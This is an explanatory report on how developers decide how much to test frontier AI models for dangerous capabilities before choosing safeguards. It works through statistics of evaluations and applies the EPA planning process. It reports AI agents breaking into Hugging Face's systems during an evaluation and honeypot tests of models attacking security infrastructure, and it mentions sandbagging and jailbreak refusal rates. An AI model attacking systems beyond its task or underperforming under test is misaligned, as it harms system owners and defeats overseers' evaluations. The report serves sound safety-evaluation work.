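# How much to measure an AI system's capabilities and risks before designing its safeguards

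## What must be known about an AI system before its safeguards are designed

Companies that develop the most capable AI models test each new one for abilities that could contribute to serious harm, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a biological weapon. They use the results to choose safeguards. A safeguard is anything that lowers the chance or size of harm, such as a filter that blocks dangerous requests, protection against theft of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which let anyone who copies them run it), isolation of the model during testing, or limits on who may use it. Developers usually choose safeguards when they have done only part of the measuring, so they have to judge how much to find out first and how to allow for what they still don't know.

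In August 2026, OpenAI had to design safeguards for a model called Astra before it knew how capable the model was. On 10 August, Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that Astra had done well enough in early tests that OpenAI could not rule out the highest level of cybersecurity ability in its safety policy. OpenAI called the finding preliminary and kept testing. Meanwhile, it had to decide how the filters should treat questions about software flaws, which customers should get the model's full abilities, how to guard the weights, and whether its own staff could keep working with the model. It paused internal work that did not meet a stricter security standard. On 1 September, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model had reached the highest level. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), it released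 Astra two days later, 24 days after the Help Net Security report.

### Capability, tendency, exposure and risk

A hazardous property of an AI system is a capability or a tendency that could contribute to serious harm. A capability is what the model can do when someone tries to get the most out of it. OpenAI measured Astra's capabilities partly with ExploitBench, a set of tasks in which a model must turn a known software vulnerability into a working attack. Astra scored 100%. Experts also had the model attack a well-protected browser and operating system. It found previously unknown flaws and combined them into working attacks, one of which escaped the browser's sandbox and ran commands on the host machine. A capability measurement can therefore be a percentage or a description of something the model did, and OpenAI relied on both.

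Tendency, which researchers often call propensity, is what a model does when given the chance, without anyone wanting it to. OpenAI built a test of this after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cyber evaluation. The testers took the hardest tasks from that evaluation and planted "honeypots", tempting targets in the surrounding security infrastructure that a model could attack instead of solving its task. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, targeted them in 56% of tests, and Astra in none. Both models ran without the protections that surround the commercial product. On these results Astra is the more capable attacker but also the better behaved of the two, so a measurement of capability cannot replace a measurement of tendency, or the reverse.

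Exposure covers who can use the system, how many users there are, what tools are available, and how closely anyone watches. A developer mostly measures it by counting the accounts at each level of access, the agents connected to the internet, the hours those agents run unattended, and the employees who can reach the weights. The developer also decides much of it. For Astra, OpenAI initially reserved advanced cybersecurity work for a small group of testers, planned to give defenders wider access later through a programme called Daybreak Blue, and set stricter refusals for accounts it judged to be higher risk.

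Risk is the likelihood and severity of harm when capability, tendency and exposure combine with the safeguards in place. Analysts have to estimate it because no test measures it directly. They need to measure its parts separately because an improvement in one can be offset by changes in the others. On OpenAI's set of cyber jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's refusals), GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59% of requests and Astra refused 91.5%, so the share that got past this one layer fell from 41% to 8.5%, almost a fivefold drop. If five times as many people made such attempts, about as many would succeed as before, and each success would be more useful to an attacker because Astra is more capable.

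### The if-then form of safety policies

Most large developers have a written policy for getting from measurements to safeguards. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and eleven other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI. Under a typical policy, the company describes how an AI system could lead to a catastrophe, for instance by coaching an amateur through making a known pathogen, and works out what ability the model would need to do so. That ability becomes a capability threshold, a level at which the policy calls for stronger safeguards. The company tests each new model against the threshold, and if the model has crossed it, the safeguards must be in place before the company goes further.

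*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compares twelve policies. Nine contained capability thresholds, all twelve contained safeguards for deployment, and eight set conditions for halting development. California law, through Senate Bill 53, also requires large developers to publish how they define and assess capability thresholds. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models asks signatories to define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that the model has not yet reached, so a developer has to consider the next tier before its model reaches it.

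It helps to decide in advance how to respond if a model crosses a capability threshold, because no launch date depends on the answer yet. But it is hard to tell whether a model has crossed one. Tests produce scores on tasks, while thresholds mostly describe what people could do with the model's help, so someone has to argue from one to the other. Developers handle this differently. METR found that xAI relied heavily on numerical benchmarks, while Microsoft chose qualitative thresholds because the understanding of these risks was still immature. In October 2024, Anthropic dropped tests fixed in advance because it thought they could miss new dangers or set off an alarm too early. It instead required a reasoned case that a model was far enough below the threshold.

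### High, Critical and the AI Safety Levels

The labels that come up most often are OpenAI's High and Critical, which grade what a model can do, and Anthropic's AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which grade the protections around it. The 2023 version of Anthropic's policy also used the term for models. The entries below draw on OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and, for the ASLs, on version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025).

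| Label | Ability that sets it off | Protection it calls for | Standing in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| High (OpenAI) | Significantly increases an existing route to severe harm, e.g. real help for a novice in making a known biological threat | Security controls during development; safeguards before release | In use; OpenAI is rewriting the framework |
| Critical (OpenAI) | Opens a new route to severe harm with no ready precedent, e.g. finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help | Safeguards during development too, whatever the release plans | In use, with Astra as the first model at this level |
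| ASL-2 (Anthropic) | None; the default for models well below every threshold | Usage rules, training against harmful answers, security against opportunistic attackers | Survives as a name for existing protections |
| ASL-3 (Anthropic) | Significant help for people with basic technical training in making and using chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Defences against persistent misuse and against theft of weights by non-state attackers | Survives as a name for existing protections |
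| ASL-4 (Anthropic) | Substantial help for the weapons programme of a moderately resourced state | Left for a later update, apart from security against state-level theft | History |

OpenAI defines "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It measures a model's help to novices against the tools available in 2021, so a model can still be labeled High even if competing models already offer the same help.

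Anthropic changed its approach in February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now at version 3.4, no longer lists the controls that future levels of ability will require, because the company found such lists too rigid. The policy still has thresholds. One is close to the old trigger for ASL-3, and Anthropic plans to keep protections for it at least as strong as ASL-3. Another concerns novel chemical and biological weapons, and a model crosses it if a well-funded team could use the model in place of one of the few world-leading specialists the team would otherwise have to recruit. Anthropic's commitments after a crossing are looser than before. A developer "should make a strong argument" that catastrophic harm has not become significantly more likely, and Anthropic presents this as a recommendation to the whole industry that it cannot promise to follow alone. A statement that a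 model "requires ASL-4" therefore comes from an old document or an out-of-date account.

OpenAI's definitions may not last either. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that the company said in August 2026 that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, much of which dates back to 2023. The same term can also mean different things at different companies. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels, while Microsoft uses "critical" for the top level of a four-level scale.

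### Two errors and two kinds of doubt

A developer can go wrong by making safeguards too weak or by putting them in place too late. The Hugging Face break-in is a recent example. Based on tests it ran afterwards, OpenAI believes the safeguards on its commercial products at the time would have prevented the break-in. If so, the company already had sufficient safeguards, but the evaluation went ahead without them.

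The opposite error is to make safeguards needlessly strict. OpenAI expects its monitors to slow or stop some legitimate work on Astra, including tasks with no obvious link to cybersecurity. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), it also acknowledged that the limits will keep some agencies and businesses from using the model to fix their own vulnerabilities. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the overhead of the new monitoring at about 20% of compute. The loss ratio is the loss from wrongly treating a system as safe divided by the loss from wrongly treating it as dangerous. It is presumably large for catastrophic harms, but counting only lost sales as the loss from caution overstates it, because defenders who cannot find a vulnerability in time also suffer harm.

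Better measurement lowers the chance of both errors, but how to improve it depends on the source of the uncertainty. Sampling uncertainty arises because testers tried only some of the possible tasks, runs or people. It shrinks as they add independent trials.

Evaluation uncertainty is doubt about whether a test measures what it is meant to measure. For example, a written exam on road signs is weak evidence of whether a learner can join a motorway in the rain, and adding more questions of the same kind would not help.

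OpenAI faced both evaluation uncertainty and sampling uncertainty when it tested Astra. The model's perfect score on ExploitBench raised the concern that it had seen the material in training and that the score therefore partly reflected memory. More old vulnerabilities would have had the same problem, so the company assembled a new set from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. This removed much of the evaluation uncertainty but left a good deal of sampling uncertainty, because with 20 tasks each success changes the score by five percentage points.

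### Why the order is awkward

Safeguards take too long to build for developers to wait until a model is finished and measured before starting. In October 2024, Anthropic (2026) used its policy's change log to describe the ASL-3 protections it was building. The filters and monitoring had four layers: access controls, classifiers that screen requests and answers as they appear, slower and deeper checks afterwards, and a procedure for responding to new jailbreaks. The security plans ranged from requiring several people to approve any access to the model weights to regularly sweeping the offices for surveillance devices. In mid-May 2025, Anthropic's policy still placed all its models under ASL-2, so the company had started building these protections at least seven months before its policy required them.

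OpenAI had less time with Astra between the first warning and the release, but it already had safeguards to build on. It had strengthened its cyber safeguards with every launch since February 2026, when it first treated a model as High in cybersecurity. It had also prepared early in biology, setting out stronger safeguards in June 2025 as its models approached the High threshold. But its April 2025 framework contained no standard for Critical safeguards and only required the company to halt further development until it had specified one.

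Testing comes late. Tests of an unfinished model are an imperfect guide to the finished one, and even a finished model becomes more capable as people find better ways to prompt it, equip it with tools or train it further. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy called for considering a full reassessment after six months of such improvements. One remedy would be to test an earlier, weaker model and leave a margin for growth. Anthropic's first policy included such a margin, a sixfold buffer in scale, but the company dropped the figure in October 2024 because, it said, it could not confidently predict with its techniques how large the buffer should be.

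A positive result also proves much more than a null result, in which the dangerous ability or behaviour does not appear. One working attack proves that a model has an ability, so nobody needed a larger sample once Astra had broken out of the browser. After a null result, the model may lack the ability, or the testers may have picked the wrong tasks, prompted it badly, or left out a tool that a determined attacker would supply. Bringing out the most that a model can do is called elicitation, and even careful developers fall short at it. Anthropic admitted in 2024 that some of its evaluations had omitted basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several answers, though it thought the resulting underestimate was probably small. OpenAI also allows for sandbagging, where a model performs differently under test than in real use, and its framework lets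 evaluators assume a cautious upper bound in place of the observed score.

The asymmetry between positive and null results has limits. A high score can come from memory, as with ExploitBench, and some thresholds require breadth. OpenAI's Critical level refers to exploits in "many" well-protected systems, so a single break-in, however impressive, does not show that a model has reached it. Null results also differ in weight. Astra's clean record in the honeypot tests means more because GPT-5.6 Sol failed the same tests so often, which shows that they can detect the behaviour.

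Still, it is harder to show that a model lacks a dangerous capability than that it has one, and it gets harder as models improve. When Anthropic judged in February 2026 that its model Claude Opus 4.6 was below a threshold for automating AI research, it conceded that confidently ruling the threshold out was increasingly difficult and took more subjective judgement than it would like. Under version 2.2 of its policy, then still in force, if the company could not show that a model was sufficiently far below a threshold, it would act as though the model had passed it. Applying a threshold's safeguards because one cannot rule out that the model has crossed it is called precautionary activation. OpenAI followed the same logic in August 2026 when it tightened controls on Astra before it had reached a verdict. The rule protects against safeguards that are too weak, but it also applies strict safeguards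 to every model too close to the threshold to judge, including those that never needed them.

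## Deciding which measurements would change the design

A developer could measure a great deal about a model without changing any of its safeguards. To find the measurements that would change the design, the developer can write down, before running a test, which safeguards it would build after each possible result. If it would build the same safeguards in every case, the design doesn't depend on that test.

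The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has turned this into a formal procedure. It requires systematic planning before data collection in any programme it funds or regulates. For choices between two actions, it recommends a seven-step method called the Data Quality Objectives process. EPA's *Guidance on Systematic Planning Using the Data Quality Objectives Process* (2006) illustrates the steps with a waste incinerator that has begun to burn electrical appliances and batteries, so its ash may contain cadmium. For each container of ash, the company must choose between a municipal landfill and a much more expensive one for hazardous waste.

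A developer with a new model faces a similar choice about a biology filter, which blocks requests for help with dangerous pathogens. The filter costs money to run and turns away some legitimate researchers, so the developer would rather leave it off if the model can't help anyone make a weapon.

### The seven steps, applied to a biology filter

In step 1, the team states the problem and settles who decides. At the incinerator, the plant manager leads, with an engineer, a chemist and a quality specialist who knows some statistics. The filter's team needs someone with the authority to hold back a release, along with biologists, evaluators and the engineers who would build the filter. The team then sketches how harm could occur, which EPA calls a conceptual model. For example, a person with basic laboratory training might get stuck where novices usually do, and the AI system might help them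 continue. EPA warns that mistakes in this sketch carry over into every later step. If the danger is instead a skilled team designing something new, even a flawless trial with novices would miss it.

Step 2 turns the problem into a question and a list of actions that could follow from the answer. In EPA's example of lead dust in a home, the actions range from removing the children and dealing with the paint, through specialised cleaning, to doing nothing. Similarly, the developer could put a strict filter on every account, put it only on unverified accounts, block a short list of the most dangerous requests, or leave the filter off. For simplicity, suppose the choice is between the strict filter and none, and the question is whether the model helps novices enough to need the filter.

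In step 3, the team lists the information needed to answer the question, checks whether existing data would be enough, and chooses a source for the action level, EPA's term for the dividing line between the actions. In the incinerator example, the action level comes from federal waste rules. A developer would take one from its own policy, such as OpenAI's comparison with the tools available in 2021. The team must also confirm that a suitable method exists. If none does, it may have to return to step 2 and revise the question slightly. A developer can choose among written exams, protocols that experts grade, and laboratory trials with novices, but these measure different things, and only the trials come close to addressing the question in step 2.

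Step 4 sets the boundaries of the study, including how much a single decision covers. EPA advises against making this unit so large that a mistake would waste an unacceptable amount of money, or so small that a mistake would endanger health. In the incinerator example, each container gets its own decision. For the filter, a sensible unit might be one version of the model, with its tools, in one product. Vetted laboratories could get a separate decision. The team should also say how long the result will hold, because people will find better ways to prompt the model.

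Step 5 is the most useful for ruling out unnecessary tests. The team imagines having perfect information and writes an "if... then... else" rule. The incinerator's rule is that if the mean cadmium in liquid leached from the ash is at least 1.0 milligram per litre, then the container goes to the hazardous-waste landfill, else to the municipal one. For the filter, with a made-up action level, the rule could be that if novices with the model would complete at least 10 percentage points more of the procedure than novices with 2021 tools, then the team applies the filter, else it releases the model without it.

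Sometimes the team finds that it has planned the same action for either result of the trial. A company might intend to run the filter anyway because its customers expect it, or because its next model will almost certainly need it. The company can then cancel the trial or redesign it to answer a question that is still open, such as which topics the filter should cover.

In step 6, the team stops assuming it has perfect information and decides how often it is willing to be wrong. It first picks a baseline, the condition it will presume until the data show otherwise. In the incinerator example, the baseline is that the ash is hazardous, because wrongly sending hazardous ash to a municipal landfill could endanger people's health, while the opposite mistake costs only money. The same reasoning suggests presuming that the model is dangerous. The team then sets what EPA calls the gray region, a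 range next to the action level where measurements can't reliably show which side of the level the true value is on and a mistake does little damage. The incinerator's gray region runs from 0.75 to 1.0 milligram per litre. For the filter, it might run from 5 to 10 points of extra help, and the team would accept often filtering models in that range unnecessarily.

Outside the gray region, the team sets a limit on each error. Federal rules allow the incinerator at most a 5% chance of clearing ash that is at the action level. Its planners used an economic analysis to help choose the other limit, which is a 20% chance of paying for hazardous disposal when the true level is between 0.25 and 0.75. For decisions in general, EPA suggests starting with a 1% limit for both errors and writing down the reasons for any looser limit. For the filter, the team might allow a 1% chance of clearing a model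 at the action level and a 20% chance of filtering one that gives less than 5 points of help.

These limits apply to a single decision, and EPA points out that the chance of at least one mistake grows with the number of decisions. If a developer tests ten dangerous models, each with an independent 5% chance of wrongly passing, there is a 40% chance that at least one does. At 1% each, the chance is just under 10%.

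The team doesn't design the test until step 7, when it uses the limits from step 6 to work out details such as the number of participants. For the incinerator, the plan is to take eight mixed samples from each container, at a cost of $3,040, although the company had hoped to stay below $2,500. When no affordable design meets the limits, EPA suggests loosening them, widening the gray region, finding more money or changing the scope of the decision. The developer could also drop the trial and install the filter, since it already presumes that the model is dangerous. EPA also allows a cheaper screening study that samples only where experts expect the worst contamination. For the filter, that might mean testing the few steps where biologists think the model would help most, and running the full trial only if the model does help with them.

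In the incinerator case, a laboratory can measure cadmium against a legal limit, but for the filter decision a developer has to turn a phrase like "significant help" into a number before step 5 makes sense. Anthropic's worry that tests fixed in advance could miss new dangers applies here too. But EPA expects teams to revise earlier steps as they learn more, and the incinerator company ran a pilot study before it planned anything. The process does rule out choosing the standard after seeing the score. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes the same order in general risk-management standards, under which an organisation sets its criteria for acceptable risk during planning, before it analyses any risk.

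### How strong a null result has to be

EPA discourages teams from setting error limits by habit, for example at 5% and 20%. It tells them to weigh the consequences of each error but gives no formula for doing so. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) derives one for null results. Its two inputs are the loss ratio, L, and the prior odds, O. The prior odds are the chance that the system is dangerous divided by the chance that it isn't, as judged before the test. A 20% chance of danger gives odds of 0.2/0.8, or 0.25.

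Suppose the test finds nothing. Releasing without the safeguard is then the better choice if

chance of danger × loss from wrongly treating the system as safe ≤ chance of safety × loss from wrongly treating it as dangerous,

where both chances take the null result into account. Rearranging this gives

odds of danger after the test ≤ 1/L.

By Bayes' rule, the odds after the test equal the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio of the result. For a null result, this is the probability that a dangerous system would produce it, divided by the probability that a safe one would. Substituting gives the rule:

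likelihood ratio of the null result ≤ 1/(L × O).

Passing a test is strong evidence of safety when the likelihood ratio is low, meaning that a dangerous system would be much less likely to pass than a safe one. At a ratio of 1, passing is no evidence of safety, because both would be equally likely to pass.

In Kaur's example, a regulator considers an unsafe release a hundred times as bad as a needless delay and thinks the system is equally likely to be dangerous or safe. L is then 100 and O is 1, so the null result must have a likelihood ratio of 0.01 or less. A test can only achieve that if it catches at least 99% of dangerous systems. If the regulator had put the chance of danger at 10%, a ratio of 0.09 would be enough, and the test could miss up to 9% of dangerous systems.

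When L × O is below 1, as with a loss ratio of 10 and a 1% chance of danger, releasing without the safeguard is already the better choice. The threshold is then above 1, and a null result would not change the decision. Only a positive result could, so the team should ask how convincing a positive result would be.

### What a test is worth

The rule sets how strong a null result must be, but it can't be used to decide whether the test is worth running. EPA mentions Bayesian decision analysis as a way to choose between acting now and collecting more data, though its own process uses conventional hypothesis tests. The central quantity in such an analysis is the value of information, or how much a test lowers expected loss by letting someone act on the result, which is zero if every possible result leads to the same action.

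Suppose a model has a 20% chance of being dangerous. A dangerous model causes a loss of 200 unless the developer installs a filter, which costs 10 and prevents all the harm. If the developer has no test, it installs the filter, because leaving it off has an expected loss of 0.2 × 200, or 40.

Suppose the developer could run a test with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, meaning that it flags 80% of dangerous models and clears 90% of safe ones. Among 1,000 models like this one, 200 are dangerous and 800 are safe. The test clears 40 of the dangerous models and 720 of the safe ones, or 760 in all. A model that passes therefore has a 40 in 760 chance of being dangerous, or 5.3%. Releasing it without the filter has an expected loss of 10.5, which is more than the filter's cost of 10. The developer should install the filter whether the model passes or fails, so the test has no value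 for this decision.

At a sensitivity of 95%, only 10 dangerous models pass the test, along with the 720 safe ones. The chance that a passing model is dangerous falls to 1.4%, and the expected loss from leaving it unfiltered falls to 2.7, so the developer can now leave the filter off models that pass. Installing the filter on the 270 models that fail adds an average loss of 2.7 across all 1,000, and harm from the 10 missed models adds an average of 2.0. The total is 4.7 instead of 10, so the test is worth 5.3.

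The loss-ratio rule gives the same answers if L is calculated correctly. Wrongly treating the model as safe costs 200 but saves the 10 that the filter would have cost, so the net loss is 190 and L is 19. The likelihood ratio of a null result must therefore be below 1/(19 × 0.25), or 0.21. The ratio is 0.2/0.9, or 0.22, for the 80% test, which narrowly fails, and 0.06 for the 95% test, which passes. The break-even sensitivity is about 81%, so in this case the 80% test has no value and a test slightly above break-even has only a little.

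A perfect test would put the filter only on the 200 dangerous models, for an average loss of 2, so no test can be worth more than 8 here. This ceiling depends only on the chance of danger and the two costs, so a team can calculate it before anyone designs an evaluation and reject any evaluation that would cost more.

### When to stop measuring

Testing also takes time. Suppose each week of delay counts as a loss of 1 for the developer, through lost sales or help that customers go without, and the testers get better at drawing out the model's abilities as they go. Specificity stays at 90%. The sensitivities below are invented, but they follow the expected pattern of large gains at first and small ones later.

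| Weeks of testing | Sensitivity reached | Value of the result | Value after the cost of delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 0 | −1.0 |
| 2 | 90% | 3.4 | 1.4 |
| 3 | 95% | 5.3 | 2.3 |
| 4 | 97% | 6.1 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 98% | 6.4 | 1.4 |

The developer should stop after three weeks. Beyond the break-even point, each extra percentage point of sensitivity is worth 0.38, so a week that costs 1 has to add at least 2.6 points. The fourth week adds only 2. (These figures assume that the team always waits out the full period. In practice, a clear positive result would end the wait early, which makes testing a little cheaper than it looks here.)

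The team has to compare whole testing plans, including not testing. If it judged one week at a time, it would never start, because the first week costs 1 and gains nothing. If delay cost 2 a week, every testing plan in the table would lose money, and the developer should install the filter and release the model at once.

The developer might also avoid the delay by releasing with the filter on, continuing to test, and removing the filter after a null result. This works only if removing the filter saves something. Suppose that, of the filter's total cost of 10, building it costs 4 and running it costs 6. The 95% test is then worth 2.4, less than before because the developer pays to build the filter whatever the test finds. Ignoring the cost of running the filter during the test, this is still slightly more than the 2.3 from holding the release for three weeks. If nearly all the cost were in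 building the filter, later testing would be almost worthless for this model, though it might help with the next one.

### Safeguards worth building whatever the test shows

Even when the model passed the 95% test, the expected loss without a safeguard was 2.7. A safeguard that prevented the same harm for less than that would be worth having whether the model passed or failed, so a developer can start building it without waiting for the test. The developer can also start early on safeguards that take longer to build than the model takes to test, or that the next model will need anyway.

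Most safeguards have a part that depends on what the developer learns and a part that doesn't. The table separates these parts for four common safeguards. The entries are judgements based on how each safeguard works, and a developer with unusual costs could reasonably classify some of them differently.

| Safeguard | Property that determines its design | Measurement that could change it | Worth building whatever the test shows |
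|---|---|---|---|
| Filter coverage | The steps towards harm where the model gives real help | A trial with novices, with results for each step | The classifier and the system that runs it; the range of topics can wait |
| Weight security | What the model can do for a thief who has removed its refusals | Capability tests on a version trained not to refuse | Protection against criminals and insiders; defences against states depend on the result |
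| Access limits | How much more the model can do for skilled attackers than existing tools can, and how many users need that ability for legitimate work | Tests with experts; counts of users by type of work | Identity checks and account levels; where to draw the line between levels can wait |
| Isolation of test environments | The ability to break out, and the tendency to try | Escape tests and honeypots, run inside the isolated environment | All of it |

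Isolation is the clearest case of a safeguard that has to come before the measurement. A developer can only find out whether a model would break out of a test environment by putting it in one, and by then it is too late to start building the isolation, as OpenAI found with the Hugging Face break-in. The developer can still use the results to strengthen the isolation for later tests.

Weight security is similar, because a developer can't recall stolen weights, and a thief can run them without the company's filters. The developer should therefore measure a model without refusals, since a low score on the commercial product may only show that the refusals work. A filter is easier to adjust after release, so the developer can match its coverage more closely to the evidence. But the developer needs a working filter before it can adjust one, so it has to start building early, as Anthropic did.

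Weak evidence can also settle one part of a design and leave another open. If biologists find in an afternoon that the model gives good advice on growing viruses, the developer knows enough to put that topic in the filter. But the developer still doesn't know whether the weights need protection against a foreign intelligence service, and asking the model more questions about growing viruses probably won't settle that.

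### When the probabilities and costs are guesses

One objection is that nobody knows how likely a new model is to be dangerous, or how much damage a catastrophe would do, so the calculation gives a precise answer based on made-up numbers. Many specialists share this concern. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) asked 166 experts about 98 statements on thresholds in autumn 2024 and also included a public consultation. Participants generally agreed that reliable methods for estimating risk are lacking, and that AI companies may underestimate risks, intentionally or not, to stay below a threshold. They also agreed that developers and governments should be able to justify the thresholds they set, but did not reach a consensus on how.

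A sensitivity analysis shows how much the guesses matter; it is unrelated to the sensitivity of a test. The analyst changes one guess at a time and looks for the point where the decision changes. In the worked case, the plan was to run a three-week test with 95% sensitivity and leave the filter off if the model passed. With the other guesses unchanged, this plan is better than either installing the filter without testing or doing nothing if the chance that the model is dangerous is between about 2% and 32%. Two people who estimate that chance at 5% and 25% don't need to resolve their disagreement, because both should run the same test. Someone who estimates it at 50% should install the filter without testing, so their disagreement with the other two is worth resolving.

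The guess about harm can be even further off without changing the plan. With the chance of danger back at 20%, the plan holds for any harm between 30 and 430. Above 430, the developer should skip the test and install the filter, which costs 10. This holds whether the harm is a thousand or a million, so nobody has to settle on a number for the worst catastrophes.

Small changes in the estimates sometimes change a test's value. The 80% test was worthless at a 20% chance of danger, but it has some value at 19%. If the filter stopped only 90% of the harm instead of all of it, the same test would be worth 0.4. A mistake this close to the threshold adds very little to the expected loss. The problem is serious when a guess has such a wide plausible range that any of several plans could be best, and their losses differ greatly. The analysis then can't settle which plan to use, but it does show which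 guess is responsible.

Leaving the numbers out doesn't remove the guesses either. The incinerator's error limits of 5% and 20% imply a guess about L × O. They give a verdict of "safe" a likelihood ratio of 0.05/0.80, or 1/16, which justifies release only if L × O is 16 or less. A developer that borrowed these limits for a harm with a loss ratio of 100 would in effect be assuming that the chance of danger was below about 14%. That might be right, but the developer should know it is assuming it. Kaur wants evaluators to publish L and O with every null result, which would let outsiders who distrust a company's figures substitute their own. That helps with the conflict of interest, but only if the company also publishes how well its test detects danger.

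In the worked case, the plan suffers most from an error in the share of dangerous models the test is assumed to catch. If the true chance of danger were 40% instead of 20%, the three-week plan would do 1.4 worse than installing the filter at once. If the chance were 20% but the test caught 70% of dangerous models instead of 95%, the plan would do 7.2 worse. Testers can estimate the catch rate by running the test on a model known to have the ability. Kaur reports that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never publish how often their tests catch them.

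## How many trials a conclusion needs

In the worked case, the plan depended most on the share of dangerous models that the test catches, which depends partly on how many trials the testers run. Suppose a model produces a harmful result in 1% of attempts. In 20 independent trials, it has an 82% chance of producing none, so the test would probably miss it. In 299 trials, that chance falls to 5%, so the test catches 95% of such models, the same share as the test that justified leaving the filter off.

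### What a clean run rules out

Let p be the chance of a harmful result in one trial. The chance that n independent trials produce none is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance equals 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

If the true rate were higher than this bound, the testers would have had more than a 95% chance of seeing at least one harmful result. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and ln(0.05) is about −3, so the bound is close to 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Kaur traces it to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand titled "If nothing goes wrong, is everything all right?" For 100 clean trials, the rule gives 3% and the exact formula gives 2.95%; for 20, they give 15% and 13.9%. The rule always slightly overestimates the bound, so it errs on the side of caution.

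To plan a test, a developer turns the formula round and solves for the number of trials:

n = ln(0.05)/ln(1 − p).

Ruling out a failure rate of 1% or higher with 95% confidence takes 299 independent trials with no failures, and ruling out 0.1% takes 2,995. Astra did not attack the honeypots in OpenAI's tests. If that record came from 50 independent tests, its attack rate could still be as high as 5.8%, and if it came from 500, as high as 0.6%.

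These bounds can look more reassuring than they are. AdvBench is a public set of 520 prompts that ask for harmful content. A model that passes all of them has a bound of 0.57%, which still allows about 5,700 harmful results in a million comparable attempts. At that rate, someone who made 100 independent attempts would have a 44% chance of succeeding at least once. To lower the bound to one in a million, the developer would need almost 3 million clean trials.

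The 95% is how often the test would catch a model at the bound, not the chance that the tested model is below it. That chance also depends on the prior odds, which is why the loss-ratio rule includes them.

A plan that allows no failures needs the fewest trials to rule out a given failure rate, but a good model can fail it. If the developer wants to rule out a rate of 1% and the true rate is only 0.1%, the model has a 26% chance of at least one failure in 299 trials. Allowing one failure raises the requirement to 473 trials, and allowing two raises it to 628. The developer has to choose among these plans before testing. If it starts with 299 trials, sees a failure and then decides to accept one failure, it no longer has 95% confidence.

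### Kaur's audit of eight test suites

Kaur uses the same arithmetic to work out what public test suites can establish. The paper is a preprint by one researcher at a company laboratory, APIsec Research Labs, but its sample sizes follow from short formulas, and recalculating them gives the same numbers. Most of the sample sizes concern how far a clean run should shift the odds between the model having a given harm rate and having half that rate.

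| What a clean run would do | Harm rate 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halve the odds of the higher rate | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| Leave a model at this rate at most a 5% chance of passing | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| Divide the odds by 10 | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Divide the odds by 100 | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

The regulator in the loss-ratio example needed a likelihood ratio of 0.01, so they would have to use the bottom row. That row requires 915 prompts at a harm rate of 1%, which a developer can easily run, and about 92,000 at a rate of 0.01%.

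The row with 299 trials concerns a slightly different question from the others. That many clean trials divide the odds of danger by 20 if the alternative is a model that never produces harm, but by only 4.5 if the alternative is a model that produces harm half as often, because that model would sometimes fail too. A developer that quotes a likelihood ratio should therefore say what it counts as a safe model.

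The same comparison can make a failure look reassuring. A model with a 1% harm rate should fail about five of AdvBench's 520 prompts. If it fails just one, the odds still move towards the lower rate, by a factor of almost 7, compared with 14 for a clean run. At 0.1%, one failure raises the odds of the higher rate by about half, and a clean run lowers them by less than a quarter. (This concerns only how often the model fails. For a capability that the model should not have at all, one genuine success still settles the matter.)

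For the audit, Kaur calculated what each of eight widely used suites could show at several assumed harm rates. The rates are based on published estimates and are the same for every suite. Only the number of prompts differs between suites, so the audit compares their size, not their quality. Two of the suites don't measure harmful output. XSTest's 250 safe prompts check for needless refusals, and SafetyBench consists of multiple-choice questions. Kaur includes them because people cite all eight to support the same kind of claim.

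Seven of the eight suites have the 299 prompts needed to rule out a 1% harm rate, but none has enough to rule out a 0.1% rate. A model with a 0.1% harm rate would have a 59% chance of passing AdvBench without a failure, and a 12% chance of passing even the largest suite, which has 2,100 questions. The existing suites are therefore large enough for common harms but too small for rare ones, and this conclusion doesn't depend on the exact rates Kaur assumed.

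Kaur then asks when using a larger suite stops being realistic. With a budget of 100,000 independent trials, a clean run can't halve the odds if the harm rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000. That is the most generous limit, and for a regulator who needs to divide the odds by 100, the limit is about 9 in 100,000. The budget is an assumption, and ten times as many trials would lower either limit tenfold. Kaur doesn't claim that the rate of any particular danger, such as help with biological weapons, falls below the limit, because nobody has good estimates of those rates.

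When a harm is that rare under ordinary prompts, a developer will usually learn more from better attacks than from more prompts. Suppose a campaign by skilled testers would succeed against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones. One failed campaign would then divide the odds that the model is dangerous by nine, about as much as 4,400 clean prompts would at a harm rate of 0.1%. If the campaign would also succeed against 85% of safe models, its failure would divide the odds by only 1.5. These success rates are invented, and a developer would need a positive control to estimate the rate for dangerous models. An expert who sends a hundred prompts, adjusting each one in light of the last answer, has run only one trial. A second trial means starting again with a different expert or a fresh approach.

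### Related prompts and repeated runs

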